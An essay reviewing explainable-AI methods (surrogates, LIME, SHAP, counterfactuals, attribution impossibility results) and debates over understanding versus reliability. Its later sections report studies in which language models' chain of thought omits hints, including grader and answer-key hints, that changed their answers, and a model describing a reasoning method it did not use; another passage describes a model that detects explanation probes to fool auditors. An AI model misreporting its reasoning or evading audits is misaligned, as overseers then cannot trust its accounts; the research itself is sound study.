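The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is a standard example of an approximation that still gives understanding. It relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas through a constant R, and it falsely treats the molecules as tiny spheres that do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for the molecules' size and attraction and is accurate over a wider range, but a student who learns the simpler law can still understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Similarly, to study why vampire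 bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. These false assumptions remove the effects of chance and the reshuffling of genes, which makes it easier to see how bats benefit from returning favours.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies this idea to machine learning. Philosophers of science have usually required an explanation to be true, since otherwise they would have to accept that phlogiston explains fire. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for the individual decisions of an opaque model, and proposes aiming instead for understanding, which tolerates some falsehood. A subway map gets the distances and the course of the tunnels wrong, but passengers can find their way with it as long as the lines, stations and interchanges are right.

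Páez accepts an approximation only if it fits the original model well, its users know where it stops fitting, and they can understand it. How closely it must fit depends on what they want it for. There is little evidence on whether users can understand such approximations. Páez cites an experiment in which decision tables worked better than trees or rules on credit-scoring problems, but the participants were 51 graduate business students. In a later paper, *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a study with users.

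### Approximating the whole model

A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers train to imitate the outputs of an opaque one. Páez prefers surrogates of the whole model to methods that explain one decision at a time, because Páez thinks that understanding a model's decisions requires a broader understanding of the model. Similarly, someone who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but needs a broader understanding of the climate to say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. A loan officer who changes one input after another and watches the output collects scattered facts that may not hold for the next applicant.

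This is too strict for an officer who only wants to know whether £4,000 more income would have changed one refusal, since the officer can find out by rerunning the model. But Páez is right that the officer would learn little about other applicants that way.

The best example in the later paper is a decision tree that researchers extracted from a random forest. The forest used patients' prescriptions, diagnoses and demographics to classify them as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the forest, but participants in a user study answered more questions about risky groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez suggests that patients could also learn from the tree that lower cholesterol and less smoking would help put them in the low-risk class. They would learn how the classification changes, but not whether they would be less likely to get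 diabetes. Páez concedes that surrogates such as this tree do not supply the causal knowledge needed for that.

Two other examples in the paper support the view less well. One is a set of rule lists for predicting strokes, and the other is a checklist for judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. The checklist used only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court, and on 165,000 cases it did about as well as random forests with 64 features. But researchers fitted the rule lists and the checklist to records of patients and defendants, without imitating an opaque model. They are replacements for opaque models, of the kind Rudin recommends, so studying them does not show what an opaque model does.

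Páez also denies that surrogates are idealisations in either of the usual senses. In one sense, physicists leave out a complication, often hoping to put it back when their methods improve, but a surrogate with all the detail restored would be the original model. In the other, an idealisation keeps only the causes that matter, but many different surrogates can imitate a model equally well, so a user cannot assume that any one of them has isolated those causes. Páez therefore treats a surrogate as a tool and judges it by whether people can use it to predict and manipulate the original. This weakens the comparison with gases but makes the view easier to test, because much of what has to be tested is simulatability.

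### Explaining one decision

Most post hoc methods in common use explain single outputs. The best known, LIME, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a bank's model refused an applicant, the program makes many altered copies of her application, with different incomes, debts and so on, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model h with only a few features, by minimising

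Σ π(z) × (g(z) − h(z))² + a penalty for each feature used.

Here z runs over the copies, g(z) is the bank's output for a copy, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the real application. The coefficients of h are the explanation. For a photograph, the program makes the copies by greying out some regions. In one demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately trained it on photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow.

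The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the bank's model approves everyone who earns at least £30,000 and refuses everyone else, and the applicant earns £26,000. If the incomes in the copies differ from hers by up to £3,000, the model refuses them all and LIME gives income a weight of zero. If they differ by up to £10,000, income becomes the decisive feature. Both results are correct for the range of incomes they cover.

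SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, uses a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributes. In SHAP the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the share of feature i is

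φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is what i adds to the set. The first is a weight, chosen so that the total is the average of what i adds over all the orders in which the features could join.

In a hypothetical model, a patient's risk is 10 per cent with neither feature A nor feature B, 30 per cent with A alone, 20 per cent with B alone and 60 per cent with both. The two features can be taken in only two orders.

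| Order | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A receives 30 points and B 20, which together make up the rise from 10 to 60. These scores don't show how the features work together. A alone adds 20 points, B alone adds 10, and the remaining 20 appear only when the patient has both. The formula splits those 20 points equally, so a model in which A always added 30 and B always added 20 would get the same scores. A doctor who wants to know how the output would change if this patient no longer had A can't use A's score of 30, because the output would fall by 40 points, from 60 to 20.

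Lundberg and Lee prove that these are the only additive scores with the following properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But calculating the scores exactly soon becomes impractical, because 30 features already form more than a billion combinations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes how the general version of SHAP instead approximates the scores by assuming that the features are independent and the model is linear. The model also needs a value for each "unknown" feature, so the program uses values from other people. If it treats age and pregnancy as independent, it will run the model on pregnant 80-year-olds, and the scores will partly reflect the model's output for patients who do not exist.

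A program that produces counterfactual explanations searches for the smallest change to the input that would change the output. It therefore needs a way to compare the sizes of changes, and it is not obvious whether £4,000 more income is a larger change than £3,000 less debt or two more years in the same job. Páez points out that there is no principled way to choose the measure, though the choice can determine what a bank tells an applicant.

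For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch of the image, record how much the output falls, and repeat this for every patch. Another method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank image x′ and changes it gradually into the real image x. The score of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which adds up the pixel's effect on the output along the way. The scores of all the pixels sum to the difference between the outputs for x and x′. Rudin's complaint about saliency maps applies to medical images too. Páez reports that on heat maps from a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, even the hottest region contains both useful and useless information. A doctor has to guess what mattered, and may well guess what she already believed.

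A program can also explain an output by showing the training cases that the model treats as most similar to the new case. Páez mentions a proposal to use this method in medicine, where doctors often justify a treatment by referring to earlier cases. The explanation contains no scores, but the doctor still has to work out how the cases are alike.

### The words that change the answer

Scoring every feature works badly for text, because nobody can take in thousands of scores. Martens and Provost developed a counterfactual method that instead explains a document's classification with a set of words. Removing all of these words changes the classification, but removing only some of them does not.

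For example, an invented classifier labels a page as adult if its score is above zero. Every page starts at −0.4, and the words "adult", "enter" and "age" add 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, so a page with all three scores 1.0. Removing "adult" lowers the score to 0.4, and removing "enter" as well lowers it to −0.1, which changes the label. Removing any other pair leaves the score above zero, so the explanation is "adult" and "enter".

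The program begins by removing each word separately. If no single removal changes the class, it takes the word whose removal lowered the score most, tries removing it together with each of the other words, and continues from the most promising combination. It skips combinations that contain an explanation it has already found. Martens and Provost prove that for a linear model the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. The program removes the words with the largest contributions first, so no other set of the same size could lower the score further. This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear models.

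They tested the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. A linear classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of the test pages correctly. With a limit of 30 words, the program explained 84 per cent of the adult classifications it tried, and the shortest explanations averaged 15 words. Finding the first explanation took about three seconds. For a nonlinear classifier, the program explained 82 per cent, with an average of 11 words, but needed almost three minutes because that classifier ran slowly. Listing the words with the largest weights in the linear model was much less useful, because the list had to include more than 2,000 words before it could explain even half the pages.

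The explanations also exposed faults in the data. Some pages that the classifier seemed to have wrongly labelled as adult had explanations full of pornographic terms, so the human labels were probably wrong. Other mistakes were the classifier's. Removing "searches" and "airline" from one page was enough to change its classification. Another page's explanation included "investments", "index" and "fund". Martens and Provost looked up the most similar training page, which shared 44 of its 57 words and was also labelled adult. It was probably a list of links, and they could not tell whether its label was wrong or the page had adult images that a text classifier would miss. They also ran the method in reverse on 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed, and found harmless words, such as "blog" and "policy", that had outweighed the evidence that the pages were adult.

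This is good evidence that such explanations can help a team find bad labels and odd associations. But Martens and Provost interpreted the explanations themselves and did not test whether managers or customers would draw the same conclusions. The linear classifier also had many explanations per page, about 25. For one page, three explanations shared five words and had "enter", "erotica" or "kinky" as the sixth. Each is true, but a reader who sees only one may think its words were the only ones that could have changed the classification.

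### Understanding or rationalisation

Critics say post hoc methods produce rationalisations. They argue that a surrogate calculates something different from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs, so people who study it only think they understand the original. Defenders accept these differences but deny that they rule out understanding. People learn from the ideal gas law even though it leaves out forces that affect the pressure and is sometimes wrong. Defenders say LIME simplifies in similar ways. It gives most features a weight of zero to show that they made little difference for similar inputs, and it ignores large changes to the input so that the user can concentrate on small ones.

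The comparison is fair, but it depends on physicists knowing the gas law's limits. They know that it fails at high pressure, and why. They also know that it ignores the attraction between molecules, so the omission does not mislead them. A doctor who sees five features in a LIME explanation may not know whether the program dropped the sixth because it had no effect or to keep the list short. The argument therefore needs Páez's condition that users know the limits of an approximation, and most explanations that experts see on a screen do not meet it.

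A learned model has one advantage over a gas, because anyone with access can easily run it again on any input. This partly answers Rudin's worry about the judge who does not know whether an explanation is wrong about the defendant in court. The judge's staff can run both models on this defendant and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. If the outputs agree, the reasons may still differ, as they may have done when ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS gave weight to race. To check whether the original also uses race, the staff would have to change only the defendant's recorded race and run it again. They cannot do this if the model's owner refuses access. Rudin's objection is therefore strong when nobody can check the approximation, but much weaker when the expert's organisation controls the model.

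### When explanations disagree or change

LIME and SHAP can rank different features as the most important for the same output. They can disagree without either being mistaken, as an invented model with blood pressure as its only input shows. Suppose the average patient has a predicted risk of 20 per cent and this patient has 30. SHAP compares her with the average patient and gives her blood pressure +10 points, because the scores have to add up to the difference from the average. LIME compares her with patients very like her. If her blood pressure is already past the peak of the model's risk curve, slightly higher pressure would lower her predicted risk, so LIME gives blood pressure a negative weight.

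Defenders reply that scientists also use conflicting models, each of which can be useful for its own purpose. This is a good answer when users know which comparison they are looking at, but it does not help a doctor who sees only a bar labelled "importance". Nor does it justify disagreements that come from poor approximation.

Running the same method twice can also give different results. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of the uncertainty in LIME to the randomly altered copies of the input it uses, since different copies lead to different coefficients. Using more copies reduces this variation but leaves open how much they should differ from the original. Páez points out that adding a constant to the input data can change attributions without affecting the model's performance, and that two images that look identical to people can get the same label but very different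 explanations. Páez takes this as a reason to prefer surrogates of the whole model, or at least to combine the two approaches, but concedes that a decision tree can change completely after a small change in the training data, so surrogates have the same weakness.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem for auditors. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects these inputs and makes fair decisions on them, while discriminating against real applicants. Repeating the explanation would not reveal this, because the model would look fair every time. An auditor would have to test the model on real applications, or on altered ones that the model cannot distinguish from real ones.

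### What attribution scores cannot do

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. For any moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, such scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves.

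In the blood pressure example, the scores must add up, so the patient gets +10 points whether the curve is rising or falling at her blood pressure. A doctor who takes +10 to mean that higher pressure would increase the predicted risk will be right about one model and wrong about the other, and cannot tell from the score which model they are using.

Attributions can still work in some cases despite the theorem. If the doctor knew that the curve was a straight line, she could work out its direction from the score and the average blood pressure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend an easy alternative, running the model again with slightly higher pressure. Once users have decided exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can answer the question better than a more complicated attribution method. This counts against using attributions as a general-purpose explanation, but a defender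 of approximation can accept it, since the reruns leave the model just as opaque.

Another limit concerns features that carry nearly the same information, such as two laboratory tests that rise and fall together. Training can make a model rely on either one, almost by chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, a result checked with 305 theorems in the proof language Lean. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. If one trained model relies on the first test and another on the second, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. The paper proposes averaging SHAP scores over many trained models. The average is a steadier measure of what such models tend to use, but it may be wrong about the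 one model a hospital has installed.

Advice to applicants runs into a similar conflict. A lender might offer only small and large loans, and refuse requests between £40,000 and £60,000. Someone who asks for £41,000 should ask for less, and someone who asks for £59,000 should ask for more. Suppose the sign of a score for loan size tells applicants which to do. If the score changes smoothly between the two requests, it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though a modest change would get the request approved. If the score jumps, two almost identical applicants get opposite advice. The lender can avoid the problem by telling applicants about both options, but a single score cannot express both.

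### Two tests of faithfulness

One way to test a surrogate is to run it and the original model on the same cases and count how often they agree. When Martens and Provost used a decision tree to imitate their web page classifiers, a 327-node tree agreed with the classifier on only 87 per cent of pages. The human labels agreed with the linear classifier on 96.2 per cent of pages and with the nonlinear one on 93.3 per cent, though they don't explain how either classifier works.

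A model and its surrogate can agree on most cases without relying on the same features. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question, and the model is right in 96 per cent of cases and the surrogate in 95 per cent. They can disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, which is at most 9 per cent of cases, so they must agree on at least 91 per cent, whatever features they use. High agreement does show that the surrogate can predict the model's outputs on similar cases. To find out whether the two rely on the same features, a tester needs cases that the model gets wrong or cases where the usual clues conflict, such as a photo of a husky in snow when most of the snowy photos show wolves.

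The other test is to remove the features named in an explanation and see whether the output changes more than it does after removing the same number of other features. Martens and Provost's word sets pass by definition, because the program accepts a set only if removing it changes the class. Passing shows that the named features together affected this output, but not how the model combines them or that no other set would have done as well.

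Failing the test is harder to interpret. If an X-ray has two marks and either would be enough for the network's answer, covering one of them changes nothing, although the network responds to both. Covering part of an image also makes the image unusual, so the network may react to the grey square instead of the missing tissue. This is less of a problem for classifiers that use word counts, because a page with a few words removed still has counts much like those of an ordinary page.

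An explanation can pass both tests and still mislead a doctor about the disease. Suppose a thermometer reads too high in warm rooms, and a model that predicts infection corrects for this by subtracting an amount that depends on room temperature. A faithful explanation will give room temperature a large score, and changing that input will change the output, even though room temperature has nothing to do with whether the patient is infected.

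## The view that an explanation must answer the expert's own question

When a model refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know what to change, the loan officer whether the refusal is a mistake, and the regulator whether the model treats women worse than men. A faithful list of the features behind the refusal may answer none of these questions. Some researchers conclude that an explanation is good or bad only as an answer to somebody's question.

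Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the fullest case for this view, drawing on more than 250 publications in philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to each other. Miller complains that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help others. In Miller's account, explaining includes an exchange that continues until the other person understands. A program such as SHAP outputs scores but doesn't provide this exchange.

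### Why this rather than that

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in pictures from a few simplified features. The rows for three insects show how much the explanation depends on the foil.

| Type | Legs | Sting | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
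|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

An entomologist who asks why the program labelled a picture as a fly rather than a beetle needs to hear that the insect has five eyes instead of two. If she had expected a bee, the number of eyes wouldn't answer her question, because bees also have five. She would need to hear that the insect has two wings and no sting. The two answers explain the same label but cite different features. An attribution that compares the insect with the average picture answers neither question directly.

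Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a complete answer need only cover the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. Rudin's saliency maps for the husky and the flute fail by this standard, because someone who asks why the network chose one rather than the other learns almost nothing from them.

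Miller also finds that explanations are selective and social. People pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. Most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing every earlier cause. People find causes more satisfying than statistics, so "most patients like this have the disease" is a poor answer unless something explains why they do. People also adapt their explanations to what they think the listener already believes. In Miller's invented dialogue, a user asks why a program labeled an animal a spider rather than a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the program counted them, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it did not choose octopus. Most of these questions arise from the previous answer, so the designer of a fixed chart could not have anticipated them all.

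This is good evidence about what people ask for, but weaker evidence about what experts need. Miller deliberately concentrates on everyday explanations, and much of the research concerns how people explain one another's behaviour. Miller also says that biases influence which causes people select, and a radiologist checking a model for shortcuts may need to see a cause that nobody would have selected.

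Researchers were slow to act on these findings. *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (Sevastjanova and El-Assady) cites a survey of more than 200 papers on explaining models that process language. About 44 per cent of the papers used feature attributions, and less than 1 per cent used counterfactuals, which are much closer to the contrasts Miller describes.

### Five purposes and seven failures

Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, and add that the fit depends on the recipient's goal and circumstances. They list five purposes. When a bank's model refuses a loan, an explanation might persuade loan officers to adopt the model, justify the decision to the applicant, reveal that the model made a mistake, help the builders improve it, or teach the people involved something about lending. These purposes can conflict, because the builders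 most want to see the model's embarrassing mistakes, and seeing those is unlikely to persuade loan officers to adopt it.

They also list seven ways an explanation can fail, each with an example from credit scoring. The table below adapts the examples to one applicant, who earns £26,000 and would have been approved at £30,000.

| Failure | What the bank tells her |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Her employment is unstable, although the model does not use employment |
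| Irrelevant | Every feature the bank holds on her, most of which made no difference |
| Unstable | One set of important features today and another tomorrow, because the SHAP approximation uses random numbers |
| Incoherent | A chart of SHAP values that she has no training to read |
| Revealing | The income at which the model starts to approve, which the bank wanted to keep secret |
| Unnecessary | The 100 most important features, when £4,000 more income would have been enough |
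| Cherry-picked | She needs a higher income, with no mention that the model would have approved a man in her position |

Avoiding one failure can mean committing another. Telling the applicant that £4,000 more income would have brought approval is the most useful explanation, but it reveals the bank's threshold. Cherry-picking is also hard to distinguish from the selection that Miller describes, since both mean giving one or two reasons out of many. The difference is whose purpose decides which reasons to leave out. If the applicant is asking whether the bank discriminates, the statement about income is true but does not answer her question.

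A person may even respond to an explanation and ignore the output it explains. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who reads that the most important features in a prediction were the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record. The judge throws out a plea agreement, although the model had predicted a low risk of reoffending. Their definition correctly classifies this as a bad explanation for the judge, but it is hard to apply in advance. They leave an objective measure of fit to future research.

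### Explanations in prose

Language models seem well suited to answering an expert's own question. They can turn a table of SHAP scores into a paragraph for the loan officer and a simpler one for the applicant. They can also answer follow-up questions, as Miller's imaginary program did. When the model itself gives the advice, a doctor can ask it why.

A paragraph describing SHAP scores can be no more faithful to the model than the scores are. When a language model describes its own reasoning, the reader has no scores to compare the description with, so its faithfulness depends on whether the model can report what it computed.

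Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model cannot explain its own answers. When someone asks for an explanation, the model runs again and produces more text the same way it produced the answer. Sarkar holds that the model does not inspect its first calculation to produce this text, so there is no more reason to believe it than to believe the answer. Sarkar gives the example of New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received the reply that they were. Sarkar thinks such text can still help users think critically, for instance by listing arguments for and against an answer, provided that the software warns them not to treat it as an explanation.

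The argument gives a good reason to check a model's account of itself, but it does not prove the account false. A doctor can correctly predict how a colleague will read a scan without observing the colleague's thinking. A model's statements about itself might be right in the same way, but only experiments can show how often they are.

In a well-known example from 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct and fits what almost every reader believes about addition, but the network did not use it,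 and nobody could have discovered this by reading the description.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers cannot trace the calculation behind most of a model's answers, so they test its explanations by adding a known influence on the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that option. They then check whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its final answer, mentions the hint.

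Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also depended a good deal on the type of hint.

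| What the hint said | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

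Experts are quite likely to give hints like the professor's. For example, a doctor might mention her own diagnosis before asking the model for a second opinion. If the model then agrees with her, its reasoning may give medical grounds that look independent of her opinion but are not.

The percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is marked. For the main figures, Young had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of language models. This method gave 82.6 per cent on the same cases. For the professor's hint, the main method gave 53.9 per cent and the second gave 97.3 per cent. The ranking of the models also differs, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh by the main method and first by the second.

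Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 per cent, is nearly twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so a model whose answers vary between runs could have changed its answer by chance, in which case it would be accurate not to mention the hint. The evidence still supports the conclusion that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but no single percentage deserves much weight.

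People who see only the final answer are far less likely to learn of the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned it in about 87.5 per cent of cases and the final answer in about 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so an expert whose software hides the reasoning would not have learned of the hint from that model.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A network spreads its calculation over many units, so any account of it in sentences has to leave most of it out. In some models, more than half of the accounts that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* treating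 the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that helps a model with long tasks than as a story about how it reached its answer.

The researcher wants to know why the model chose C with the hint rather than B, which it had chosen without the hint. In Miller's terms, B is the foil. Unless the change was due to chance, the hint fully explains it, because nothing else differed. Reasoning that omits the hint therefore doesn't answer the researcher's question, even if the rest is accurate. But the researcher never asked the model that question, and the model was writing about which option was correct. A fairer test of whether a model can explain itself would ask it what would change its answer.

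### Asking what would change the answer

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) prompts models to edit an input so that their own prediction changes, then checks whether it does. Success correlates with model size at 0.87, and larger models' edits agree better with the reasons people give. These results are encouraging, but a model could pass the test by using what it has learned about the task, without any information about itself. For example, anyone who understands film reviews can tell that replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" should change the rating. A larger model may succeed more often simply because it is better at the task.

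*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses cases that are harder to guess. An AI agent searched models' responses, mostly to prompts from real users, for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of some code that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts at explaining it. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This is the sort of answer Miller recommends, because it identifies the one difference that mattered, and the experiment supports it.

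The researchers also gave a language model three tools that read a network's internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would change the network's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually described both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Training models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour worked better. These models improved on new cases, including cases with planted hints, which the training had not included. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. As with attributions, an expert with access to the model can run it again instead of predicting the effect of an edit.

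### Prose that raises confidence

A different problem is whether prose about another model's scores helps the reader at all. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, write explanations of its SHAP scores. The same two language models, rather than people, stood in for readers without technical training.

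In one experiment, these artificial readers estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw the SHAP scores with no explanation, with the explanation of that forecast, or with an explanation of a different forecast.

| Explanation shown | Correct estimates | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

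Accuracy hardly changed. Confidence was higher with either kind of explanation and did not differ significantly between the two, so the presence of prose seems to have mattered more than its content. The increase in confidence was small, though, and for the mismatched explanations it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

A further experiment found a larger effect. The researchers falsified the past consumption figures, lowering them in cold seasons and raising them in warm ones, which made the forecasts unreliable. The language models flagged 30 per cent of these forecasts without explanations, but only 15 per cent with them. Explanations also reduced false alarms on the genuine data from 5 per cent to 1.7, so they seem to have made the models more likely to rate any forecast as reliable. The written explanations described the SHAP scores accurately but presented them as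 sensible, and did not warn that consumption was strangely low for winter. Human experts might have noticed this themselves, and trials with doctors are a better guide to how people respond.

### Fitting beliefs or repeating them

An explanation can most easily fit an expert's beliefs by repeating them, which is a serious difficulty for this view. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice simply because the explanation does not conflict with her mental model, even though the AI model itself conflicts with it. The description of school addition fits its readers' beliefs in this way.

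Language models may make the problem worse, because what they write depends on what the user has just told them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six of them could identify a teenager's writing, then gave them the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The explanations attributed the error to the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used "stereotype" or a related word. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a report of how the model reached its judgement. Counting words cannot show what the models computed, so some of the explanations may be true, but they would look the same as apologies that are merely plausible.

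Defenders of the view reply that an explanation can fit someone's mental model without agreeing with it. Sevastjanova and El-Assady require explanations to be faithful and complete, and either to match the user's beliefs or to correct them. If a doctor is wrong about how a model works, a good explanation starts from her belief and shows where the model departs from it. The demand for completeness is mostly compatible with Miller's finding that people want only one or two causes because, given Lipton's point, an answer can be complete for the question asked and still be short.

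The reply is right, but it means that fit alone does not make an explanation good. The doctor also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by how much it satisfies her, because she has no reason to suspect a false one that matches her view. Someone has to test it against the model. Hospitals could also test the doctors by occasionally showing them an explanation written for a different patient. If they find it as convincing as the right one, something other than its account of the model is convincing them.

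## The view that tested reliability matters more than understanding

Some philosophers and doctors think the effort of testing a model's explanations before experts rely on them would be better spent testing the model's advice. In their view, a hospital should base its trust in a model on good evidence that it gives right answers for patients like the hospital's, whether or not anyone can follow how it reaches them.

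### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested reliability matters more than understanding in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although nobody is sure why it works. London traces the idea to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

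Confidence in theories has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped it early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work. London concludes that careful testing is better evidence than a plausible mechanism.

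London adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses, nobody can inspect the associations she relies on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A model's errors are easier to measure. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can read it will miss some diagnoses. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for those missed diagnoses.

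London proposes that regulators approve each model for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, after trials against current practice. This would have prevented the pneumonia model with the asthma rule from being used to decide admissions, since its makers had tested it only on predicting deaths under existing care. But someone had to notice that predicting deaths and deciding admissions were different tasks, and in this case people noticed because they could read the asthma rule.

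One weakness of the drug analogy is that aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local scanners, forms and habits, so good results in one hospital are a less reliable guide to the next. Modern drugs also go through randomised trials, while many developers report only a model's accuracy on stored records. The analogy therefore supports demanding better tests more than trusting the models now on sale.

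### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a similar position into a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor who cannot follow how a program calculates a chemotherapy dose may still be justified in believing that the dose is right. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability, which the table applies to this program.

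| Evidence | What it could mean for the chemotherapy program |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Its doses agree with known solutions and with experimental results |
| Robustness analysis | Its doses do not depend on an arbitrary simplification in the model |
| History of use | Similar programs have a record of success or failure |
| Expert knowledge | Cancer specialists have examined its doses and approve of them |

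Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge, because specialists usually have the final say in medicine. Expert knowledge is also the least independent of the four kinds of evidence. If specialists approve the doses because they would have prescribed the same ones, their approval adds little evidence where their habits are wrong.

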